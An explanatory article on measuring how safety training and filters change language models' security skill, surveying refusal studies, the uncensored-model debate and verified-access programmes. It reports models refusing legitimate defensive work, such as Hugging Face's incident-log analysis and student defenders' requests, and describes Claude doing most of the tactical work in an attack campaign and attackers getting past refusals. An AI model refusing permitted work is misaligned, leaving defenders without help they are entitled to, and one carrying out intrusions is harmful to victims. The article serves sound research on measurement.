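# Measuring the effect of safety training on language models' security capability

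## Background: safety training, refusals and security skill

Large language models do a growing share of computer security work. They look for flaws in source code and write fixes, analyze malicious programs, and break into test networks built by researchers. Their developers also train them to refuse harmful requests, and many requests for ordinary security work look harmful. To measure whether this training makes models worse at security, and by how much, a tester has to know at which stages of a model's development safety measures are added and what security skill consists of.

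### From pretraining to safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Most of its knowledge of programming languages, operating systems and past software flaws comes from this stage. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the base model also reproduces whatever patterns the training text contained, including misinformation and toxic language, because prediction was its only objective.

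**Post-training** turns the base model into an assistant. It typically begins with instruction tuning, which *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes as further next-word prediction that leaves the model able to respond helpfully to instructions. The training text for this step consists of example requests with good answers. Next comes preference training, in which people or other models choose the better of two answers to the same request. In the older method, developers train a separate reward model on thousands of these comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the answers it scores highly more probable. They limit each update so that the model does not lose its ability to write fluently. A simpler method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

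**Safety training** is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or limit help with harmful requests. It uses the same methods as the rest of post-training, but on different data. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model writes three answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a training pair with the refusal marked as better. The training data also includes short harmless requests that keep some of the sensitive wording of the harmful ones. Without them, the model would see short requests paired almost only with refusals, and it could learn to refuse a request because of its form. The same could presumably happen with vocabulary. If a word such as "exploit" appears in the training data mostly next to refusals, the likely result is **over-refusal**, which means declining legitimate requests.

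Developers sometimes mix safety data with other training data instead of adding it in a separate final step. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model for European Portuguese whose developers combined safety comparisons with mathematics, instruction following and general conversation in one mixture of 478,000 preference pairs. Safety data can also be introduced earlier, during pretraining. In an experiment described in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), one copy of a model finished its pretraining on 500 million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary web text, and another copy on the same amount of safety text. After identical post-training, the two copies refused requests at different rates. A model's tendency to refuse may therefore depend partly on its pretraining text.

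### Filters around the model

A company that offers a model to the public usually also adds a **safeguard filter**, a separate classifier or rule that blocks or reroutes requests and answers without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report for Claude Opus 5, describes a two-stage filter. A small probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic. Whatever the probe flags goes to a second language model, which takes the probe's result into account when deciding whether to block the conversation.

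Training and filters can vary independently. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block cybersecurity and biology tasks. Filters may also pass a request to another model. In its launch coverage, CyberScoop considered what users would still get if the older Claude Opus 4.8 supplied all of Fable 5's cybersecurity answers. Anyone testing such a service on security tasks would unintentionally be scoring the older model.

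OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, likewise lists refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers and offline detection as distinct layers, and warns that the extra checks can stop legitimate defensive work. A learned refusal and a filter's block look much the same to a user. Testers have to distinguish them because a developer can switch off a filter without changing the model, as Anthropic does for its own capability tests, whereas a learned refusal is part of the weights. A test through a public service measures both layers at once. Two customers could also get different scores from the same weights, because Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals access to the company's models with less blocking.

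### What security skill consists of

Security capability covers a range of tasks, and a model may be good at some of them and poor at others.

| Task | What the model works from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerable line | Source code with a known flaw | The model points to the line or lines that contain the flaw |
| Naming the weakness class | The same code | The label matches the flaw's entry in a standard catalogue |
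| Patching | The code, often with a set of tests | The patch applies, the program compiles and the flaw no longer triggers |
| Analysing malware | A malicious program, or a record of its behaviour | The model's account of the program agrees with that of human analysts |
| Hardening a system | A machine or network with weak settings | Attacks that used to work now fail, and the system still runs |
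| Solving a capture-the-flag challenge | A deliberately weak program or service | The model obtains a secret string, the "flag", that only a successful break-in reveals |
| Attacking a simulated network | A foothold on one machine in a practice network | The model reaches a set end point, such as copying out protected data |

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) arranges tasks on code as a ladder, from deciding whether code is vulnerable, through identifying the weakness class, the vulnerable line and the root cause, up to writing a patch that passes executable tests. For example, suppose an online shop's search box pastes whatever the customer types straight into a database query, so a customer who types fragments of the query language can change what the query does. The weakness class is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of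 types of software flaw. The vulnerable line is the one that assembles the query, and the patch makes the program treat the customer's text purely as data.

The attacks on simulated networks and some of the other tasks take many steps, so the model works on them as an agent inside a **harness**, the program that gives a model its tools, reads its actions and determines when a run ends. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds practice networks with weaknesses that real ones often have, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Anthropic reproduces the institute's description of a version hardened with fairly typical measures: anti-virus software on every machine, old protocols switched off and a cryptographic signature required on network traffic.

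The search box also shows why defence and offence share so much. A defender who wants to fix the flaw finds where outside text enters the program, follows that text to the query, checks that a stranger could reach this code, and writes an input that triggers the flaw. An attacker does the same. The defender then repairs the code and reruns the input to confirm that it now fails, while the attacker runs it against the live shop. Several of these steps are separate tasks in the test suite from *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026), where agents must locate a flaw, check whether it is reachable, prove that it triggers, verify a patch and write a report. The vocabulary overlaps too, since professional reviewers routinely ask about "exploitability" and "attacker-controlled input".

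Developers have tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable work within this overlap. In its account of the filters on Fable 5, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories from benign to prohibited, classing malware analysis as benign and writing or debugging malware as prohibited. Penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems, falls in between, because its legitimacy depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a prompt is poor evidence of either. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows searching for flaws in source code but blocks it in compiled programs, reasoning that attackers more often lack the source. In its October 2026 guidance for the *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic warns ordinary users that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, even though it classes that work as benign.

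### Four routes to a lower score

Safety training could lower a model's security score by making it refuse tasks. David and Gervais point out that an authorised job may require an agent to demonstrate a flaw inside a closed sandbox, and that a refusal there breaks a workflow the surrounding system has already contained. The threshold for refusing can also differ between users of the same model, because OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk.

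The model may also answer, but vaguely or badly, which a count of refusals would miss. Li and colleagues regard this as the subtler failure. A wrong line number sends the reviewer to the wrong place, a wrong weakness class distorts the risk assessment, and a plausible patch that does nothing leaves people believing they have fixed the problem.

A third possibility is a **safety tax**, a loss of general ability caused by adding safety training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small model. When its developers used human-written refusals as the preferred answers, the model assigned the wording such low probability that training towards it raised the refusal rate and made the model lose knowledge. Refusals generated by the model itself did not have these side effects. The damage came from how the developers taught refusal, so there is no reason to expect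 the same tax from every training recipe. Preference training can also reduce ability for reasons unrelated to safety. AMALIA's developers saw some Portuguese-specific skills decline at this stage and added more Portuguese data in response.

Finally, a developer may deliberately reduce a model's security skill. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it disclosed that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, that is, to lower them while preserving its other capabilities. A milder measure is to leave security out of the training. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 5. Neither measure is safety training as defined above, because neither teaches the model to decline anything. Both can still lower a security score, and a tester who sees only the score may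 well attribute the low score to refusals. A model that refuses may still have the skill, and different wording or access may bring it out. Such changes will not recover a skill that the model never acquired.

### The missing model

The effect of safety training is S₁ − S₀, where S₁ is the model's actual score and S₀ is the score the same model would have had on the same tasks, in the same harness, if it had received the same training without the safety part. A negative value means that safety training lowered the score.

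S₁ is easy to obtain, but S₀ requires a model that in most cases does not exist. To produce it, a developer would have to repeat at least the post-training without the safety data, and pay for a second model it does not plan to sell. Where safety examples are mixed with mathematics and conversation, as they were for AMALIA, there is no saved copy from just before safety training to use instead. Whoever trains the second model must also decide what replaces the safety examples, because deleting them leaves a model with less training overall. Outsiders could do this with a small model whose data and recipe are public, but they have neither for the leading commercial models. A developer that made such a version would have an obvious reason not to release it, because it would be a capable model that refuses nothing.

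Testers therefore make do with three kinds of model. The **stock model**, which supplies S₁, is the instruction-tuned model as its developer released it, with safety training intact. Comparing it with another company's more permissive model would reveal little about the effect of safety training because, as Li and colleagues point out, such pairs also differ in architecture, size and training data.

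In place of a model that never had safety training, outside researchers mostly use a **reduced-refusal derivative**, a version of a stock model that someone, usually a third party, has altered to refuse less. People share these under the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated", and their advocates and the developers disagree about the drawbacks of refusals. A derivative is useful for comparison because it shares its stock model's ancestry, but David and Gervais call such models "not perfect counterfactuals", since the alteration may change more than refusal. The derivative has also been through safety training before being altered. If that training reduced the model's general ability, or if the developer held back security skill, making the model refuse less would not necessarily restore either.

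The **helpful-only model** comes closer. It is a developer's internal version, trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic describes its own as a version "which does not include any safeguards". Outsiders can seldom run one, and they have to rely on the developer's account of what the training left out. Testers also can't assume that such a model always performs as well as it can. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check on its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version, then had another model grade each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. It makes sense to include the helpful-only version in this check, because a model could pick up some reluctance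 from pretraining text even if nobody trained it to refuse.

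## The dispute between uncensored-model advocates and developers

Some people make reduced-refusal derivatives because they believe refusals hinder legitimate users too much. Developers accept that refusals hinder these users, but argue that this is justified until they know who is asking. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about what models do when given security work, which testers can measure.

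### The case against refusals

The early argument for uncensored models had little to do with security. Eric Hartford, in *Uncensored Models*, an essay from 2023, explained why he had published versions of popular open models that refused less. Many open models of that period had learned from answers that ChatGPT wrote, so they picked up its refusals too, along with what Hartford saw as an American and progressive outlook. He gave four reasons for wanting an alternative:

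- Different cultures and political groups should be able to have models that suit them.
- Refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with evil characters.
- A model on someone's own computer should do what its owner asks.
- Anyone who wants to design their own limits has to start from a model without any.

Hartford also thought it was right for a popular public chatbot to resist questions about making bombs. Of his four reasons, the one about legitimate uses applies most directly to security work. He promised that his models would comply more often but did not promise that they would be more skilled.

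Security professionals made a more specific version of this argument in 2026. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, is named for the friction that arises when guardrails meant to protect the general public obstruct legitimate security work. For example, a model may decline to unscramble malicious code or explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the job by hand, and during a live attack the delay helps the attacker. Bianco thinks this trade-off used to be acceptable because the best hosted models were far ahead of the alternatives. He argues that it no longer is, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while new hosted models such as Claude Fable 5 have become more restrictive. He gives no measurements to show that the gap has narrowed.

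Bianco wants organisations to have the final say over what their AI systems may do, which he calls "operational sovereignty". He would keep guardrails but let each organisation manage its own. Antipov (2026) lists Bianco's proposed options in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, a summary for the Russian news site SecurityLab. An organisation can run a model on its own machines, rent cloud capacity for a model it controls, or send refused requests automatically to a fallback model. Bianco recommends first measuring how often models refuse during normal work.

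A month earlier, researchers who look for flaws by attacking software had made similar complaints. Antipov (2026) collected several of them on 26 July in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, said it is hard to confirm a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Antipov links this remark to a TechCrunch article of 23 July. An employee of a smartphone component maker that had no verified access said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task. Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat, said such policies push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM, which they can run on their own networks without a supplier's approval.

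Confidentiality is another reason, besides refusals, to run a model locally. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues use leading hosted models mainly for reverse engineering, and find flaws and build exploits on local systems so that the material stays in-house. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so the company would have reason to do this even if hosted models never refused. Counting the researchers who have switched to local models would therefore overstate the effect of refusals. Other researchers reported no serious trouble with filters, because they use AI only for preparatory work.

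### Refusals during the Hugging Face intrusion

Bianco's main example is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that refusals hampered the company's investigation. Its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Drawing on Hugging Face's longer report of 27 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

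Bianco adds that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face does not give the length of any delay in its disclosure, and it credits AI analysis with reducing days of work to hours. It also mentions a benefit unrelated to refusals, that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, and adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

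The incident is weaker evidence about safety training than about hosted services, because the guardrails may have been filters. It also does not show that an uncensored model would have done better. Bianco calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained", but Hugging Face identifies the model as Z.ai's own release and does not mention altering it. On that account, Z.ai's standard model did work that another developer's service had blocked.

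### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That day, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new strategy of selective access, under which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. The louder protest was against the US government. On 16 June, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported warnings from dozens of security leaders that the government's action against Anthropic could weaken the country's defences. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". He was objecting to government policy, so his statement should not count as a report of Fable refusing someone's work.

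Complaints about Fable's refusals followed in Hugging Face's July report and Bianco's August article. Anthropic intended many of these refusals, so they were not mistakes by the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, confirms that the extra safeguards on Fable 5 were meant to block "dual-use cyber work", meaning work that serves both defence and attack. Anthropic chose to block this whole category while knowing that some of the requests in it were legitimate.

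### The developers' case

Developers point out that the same request can serve attack or defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. OpenAI admits that restrictions have "historically created friction for good-faith work" because of this ambiguity.

Developers can also point to GTG-1002, a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. AgentLair (2026), a small blog, reports that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with human operators stepping in at four to six decision points per campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The case gives developers a reason to restrict their models, but the restrictions already in place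 did not prevent the attacks.

Anthropic adds an argument about timing. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws before similar models became generally available or reached criminals. A restriction with this purpose only has to delay attackers until defenders have made repairs. If open-weight models have caught up, as Bianco claims, the delay is short.

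The company also considers the risk greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product such as a patch or an alert. Its Claude Security service therefore uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit for one of those flaws.

### Verified access and its limits

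For people who need direct access, OpenAI and Anthropic now check the person as well as the request. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. By 14 April it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*). Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October.

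| Tier | Who it is for | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved defenders who need specialised security models | Authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws |
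| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff attack systems with permission | Penetration testing, building exploits and other offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams that test critical systems such as power grids | High-risk offensive testing, after a review involving the US government |

Even for verified users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things, at all three tiers. It can also reject applicants. Its listed reasons include having a main business other than defence, mainly serving military, intelligence or police agencies, and being at risk of being compelled to hand over access. A company that sells exploits might find it hard to qualify, however skilled its researchers are.

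OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender could use to check a repair. When an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for this, either a filter flags the conversation or the model declines and offers substitutes, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. The same model writes the demonstration for a user with Trusted Access, but declines if that user then asks it to attack a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack request.

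Trusted Access mainly reduces refusals that come from classifiers, so a tester who compares ordinary GPT-5.5 with the Trusted Access version is mostly measuring the effect of those classifiers. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive, so comparing it with the Trusted Access version involves different weights as well as different account controls.

Some verified users say the models still behave inconsistently. According to Antipov's July article, industry representatives complained that the same request could get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one on another and a refusal on a third. Users then spend time rewording requests and proving that their work is legal.

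The developers acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic warns approved users on its programme page to expect "some model refusals and classifier blocks" on permitted work. In an email of 2 September that a customer posted online, Anthropic (2026) tells users how to report suspected false positives and promises to review each block. In May, OpenAI responded to the problem by offering the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to specialists whose authorised work still met refusals.

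Neither company explained in its reply why answers would change from day to day. Models' output is usually partly random, and companies adjust their filters over time, so either could be the cause. Testers who use verified accounts should therefore repeat each request, preferably on several days, and record the access tier.

Some people who are blocked don't object. AppSec Santa (2026), an application security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and the company verified within three hours. The newsletter concluded that the block "was the right call", since the system had no information about the researcher at first. One person's experience is weak evidence of typical waiting times, but it does show that the same block can look reasonable or unreasonable depending on what information the system had about the user.

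### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models, so it gains when defenders adopt them. Cisco, which publishes Bianco's work, sells incident response services through Talos and also works with OpenAI. Cisco's chief security officer praises GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's May announcement, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies joining Daybreak. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reports that the venture capital firm gave Hartford a grant of undisclosed size and received no stake in his work.

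The developers sell the access they restrict. Anthropic limits its verification programme to paying customers, and members need separate approval before they can use it to serve clients. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for essential services and other defenders. This may well improve security, but it also makes those organisations more likely to depend on OpenAI's products. Refusals can also lose a developer customers, so not all commercial pressure favours stricter models.

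### Four claims to test separately

Both sides conflate four factual claims: that models refuse defenders, that the answers they do give are worse, that refusals do not hinder attackers because attackers use other models, and that versions modified to refuse less are better at security work. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

Neither side disputes that models refuse requests from defenders. Hugging Face ran into such refusals, both developers warn users about them, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. It is still unclear how often this happens, on which tasks, and whether filters or learned refusals are responsible. Hugging Face does not say how many of its requests failed, and Bianco recommends measuring refusal rates but gives none. Even an exact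 rate would not settle the policy questions of how many mistaken refusals are acceptable to stop one attacker and who should decide which defenders qualify for an exception.

**The answers that models do give are worse.** The advocates have said much less about this, although the trimmed answers in Antipov's article and the version checker that GPT-5.5 offers in place of a demonstration would be examples. The checker is safe and useful, but it does not show whether a repair works. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.5-Cyber suggests that ordinary safety training leaves most of the underlying skill intact. The company trained that model mainly to be more permissive, did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and does not expect it to score higher on every security test. This is a developer's statement about its own product and concerns skill in general, so a tester would still need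 to compare the quality of the answers on tasks that both versions attempt.

The two sides disagree most over the claim that refusals do not hinder attackers. Bianco writes that the adversary "pays none of this penalty" because attackers can choose a model that does not refuse. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, the company's security specialist Jeff Crume also expects some developers to leave guardrails out, but he does not conclude that the others should drop theirs. Evidence from Cisco itself complicates Bianco's claim. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes logs that attackers accidentally exposed and Talos researchers then examined. The safeguards in these cases were weak, and the attackers often got past refusals, but some were evidently still using models that had safeguards.

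The Hugging Face intrusion is a poor test of this claim, although people on the advocates' side often cite it. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article from the technology services company WWT, points out that the attacker never used a commercial service with guardrails. But the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models in an internal evaluation. Antipov's August summary notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production classifiers for that evaluation. Ordinary criminals do not have that kind of access. The WWT article also concedes that refusals exist because of what such a model can do without restrictions.

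Benchmarks can settle only part of this disagreement. They can measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, and developers and government institutes have tested individual models at two safeguard levels. Learning which models attackers choose, how long a refusal delays them, and how many give up would require evidence from investigations of real attacks. Whether a modest delay to attackers justifies a delay to defenders is a policy question.

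The advocates' best-known examples do not test whether reduced-refusal derivatives do security work better. Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, and Thompson was also talking about the GLM family. Bianco mentions models with their safety training removed mainly as an option for attackers, and thinks most attackers do not need them. A derivative that answers more requests might complete more tasks overall but be no better, or even worse, at each task it attempts.

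OpenAI's specialised models cannot settle the dispute either. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, to be more capable as well as to refuse less. If it outscored its base model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the extra capability training could account for the whole difference.

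## Counting refusals, usable answers and correct answers separately

Bianco recommended that organisations measure how often models refuse during normal work. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers, had published such a measurement five months earlier. Counting refusals is a useful start, but it doesn't show whether the remaining answers were usable or whether they were correct.

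### Refusals in a student defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, each with one request and one answer. In the competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders doing permitted work, so the researchers treat every refusal as a mistake. They counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%.

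| Group of conversations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| Prompts with attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Prompts without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| Prompts that claim authorization | 21.8% |
| Prompts that do not claim authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
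| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The attack vocabulary consists of eleven words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". Claims of authorization include "authorized", "blue team" (the defending side) and the name of the competition. The authors suggest that these claims backfire because attackers often make them falsely, so models may have learned to treat them as a warning sign.

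Attack vocabulary and claims of authorization were both rare. The paper doesn't report the size of each group, but the rates imply it. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is so close to the 11.2% for prompts without attack vocabulary that only about 120 prompts can have contained any. Those prompts produced fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so in roughly seven refusals out of eight, the student had used none of the eleven attack words. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0% for prompts that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorization, is based on about ten prompts.

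The paper's prediction test supports the same conclusion. It used classifiers trained to predict which prompts a model would refuse, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only information about attack words and authorization claims scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole prompt scored 0.827. The models were evidently reacting more to what a request was about than to particular words.

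The study also can't isolate the effect of a word. Campbell and colleagues describe the neutral requests as "semantically equivalent", but they formed the two groups by searching for the listed words. A request that contains "exploit" is probably for something different from one that doesn't. To measure the word's effect, a tester would have to submit the same request with and without it.

The paper reports a test in which a language model rewrote prompts to remove the claim of authorization but keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison between groups, but it is still imperfect. In the one printed example, the rewrite also changes the purpose of the request, from training "our cyber athletes" to improving the user's own skills. The paper also describes the prompts chosen for rewriting as ones that models had refused.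 Since models' answers vary from run to run, some of those prompts would have got an answer on a second attempt unchanged, and the paper does not report resubmitting the originals.

### How the detector shaped the result

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a list of typical phrases. Some of these are unambiguous, such as "I can't help", but the list also included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". If a model examined a student's file and correctly called it potentially malicious, its answer would have counted as a refusal. So would advice to close a network service because it could be used for an attack. Such phrases belong in good answers about malware and hardening, the two tasks with the highest reported refusal rates.

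Three of the authors checked the detector by labelling 200 answers themselves. The detector classed 50.0% as refusals, the authors classed 35.0% as refusals, and the two sets of labels matched on 80% of the answers. So 35 of the detector's 100 refusals were false positives, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100 answers. The authors may have drawn the sample to include more refusals. They call it random, but a random sample from a dataset with a 12.2% refusal rate would contain about 24 flagged answers, not 100.

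Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds. That is true of the sample but may not be of the full dataset, where the detector left almost 88% of answers unflagged. If 5% of those were refusals, they would roughly cancel out the false alarms, which made up a third of flagged answers, and the corrected overall rate would be about 12.3%, close to the published figure. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because false alarms are more likely for some tasks than for others.

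Scale's publications differ on what the 12.2% refusal rate includes. In the study, the rate combines flat refusals, soft refusals such as advice to consult a professional, and degraded help, meaning generic guidance without usable detail. But Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on Scale's blog, calls the same 12.2% "outright refusal" and adds that counting degraded answers would raise the rate.

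The study is a better guide than the blog because it sets out the method, and it contradicts the blog's description. The printed list of phrases would not catch generic guidance unless the answer also included wording such as "I'm unable to". The 12.2% is best understood as the share of answers that contain refusal-like wording. It includes some answers that helped the student and leaves out vague answers that contain none of the listed phrases. Nobody has counted those vague answers, so the blog may be right that the full rate of unhelpful answers is higher.

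Phrase matching can also miss many of a model's refusals. In *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a search for standard opening phrases found refusals in 53.5% of one model's answers to unsafe prompts, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge refusals, found them in 97.5% of the same answers. If a derivative stopped opening its refusals with "I'm sorry" but still refused as often, phrase matching would make it look much more willing to answer than it was.

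Even with a perfect detector, the Scale study could not show how safety training affects security skill, because it included no model without safety training and its three models differ in developer, size and training data. The study counted 291 refusals in 2,390 conversations, so each conversation must have contributed one answer, and the models may therefore have received different prompts. All three models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. No one graded the answers. The paper mentions a plan to correlate each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have given some evidence of practical harm, but it reports no result. The study does show that models of that generation fairly often gave refusal-like answers to people doing legitimate defensive work.

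### Test sets of harmless requests

Real prompts are hard to control, so other researchers have written harmless requests designed to look suspicious. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of these "borderline" prompts about security. It defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. Several models had rates below 15%, but one had a rate of 70%.

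A year later, in *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used the 750 harmless prompts from CyberSecEval and added their own set, XSCode. They considered the CyberSecEval prompts wordy and too focused on requests that resemble attacks. For XSCode, they generated about 5,000 short programming requests around keywords from the catalogue of software weaknesses and filtered them with a language model. Six graduate students then picked 589 by hand, spending 24 hours in total.

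They also replaced CyberSecEval's phrase matching with a language model that classifies each answer as refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate. Every answer not classified as appropriate counts as over-refusal. XSCode instead passes an answer only if the model responds and a code scanner finds no security flaw in what it wrote.

| Model | CyberSecEval prompts answered appropriately | XSCode prompts answered with secure code |
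|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.1% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| PurpCode-32B | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.2% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5% | 87.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. It probably did badly in the second because the scanner rejected its code, not because it refused short programming requests more often than requests that resemble attacks. XSCode's score combines willingness to answer with secure coding, so it can't serve as a refusal rate unless testers publish the two parts separately. The team's own model, PurpCode-32B, also had an advantage on XSCode because the team trained it with the scanner that marks the test.

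Liu and colleagues also found that safety training can reduce over-refusal. They trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model to write secure code and decline malicious requests, and its score on the CyberSecEval prompts rose from 90.1% to 97.9%. The training mix included basic security questions, and the model earned no reward when it refused them. But in the 32-billion-parameter version, the first of two training stages made over-refusal on the same prompts much worse.

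For comparison, they applied an older method called SafeCoder to the smaller model. The model's score on the CyberSecEval prompts fell to 26.3%, and its score on HumanEval+, a test of ordinary programming, fell from 79.9% to 48.8%. Because the judge counts irrelevant answers as over-refusals, some of the CyberSecEval drop may reflect lost capability rather than more refusals.

### Refusal rates measured in 2026

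Developers publish refusal rates for harmless requests across all topics, and these are now very low. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's figure of 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the refusals were concentrated in a few areas, including cybersecurity, so a security team would see a higher rate. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of any recent model for refusing harmless requests, again across all topics. A month earlier, Anthropic had tested security requests in its programming tool Claude Code and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often.

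Results from independent tests on security requests vary widely depending on what the model is asked to do. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) put 150 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Three experts had sorted the questions into benign, ambiguous and high-risk. The models answered almost all the benign questions in full, with 199 full answers out of 200 on a subset of 25 questions.

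The ambiguous questions show why refusals need to be separate from other kinds of failure. The 400 answers broke down as follows:

- 301 full answers (75.3%)
- 76 answers that gave some help but withheld the practical core
- 14 blocks by the provider, with no answer from the model
- 9 refusals written by the model

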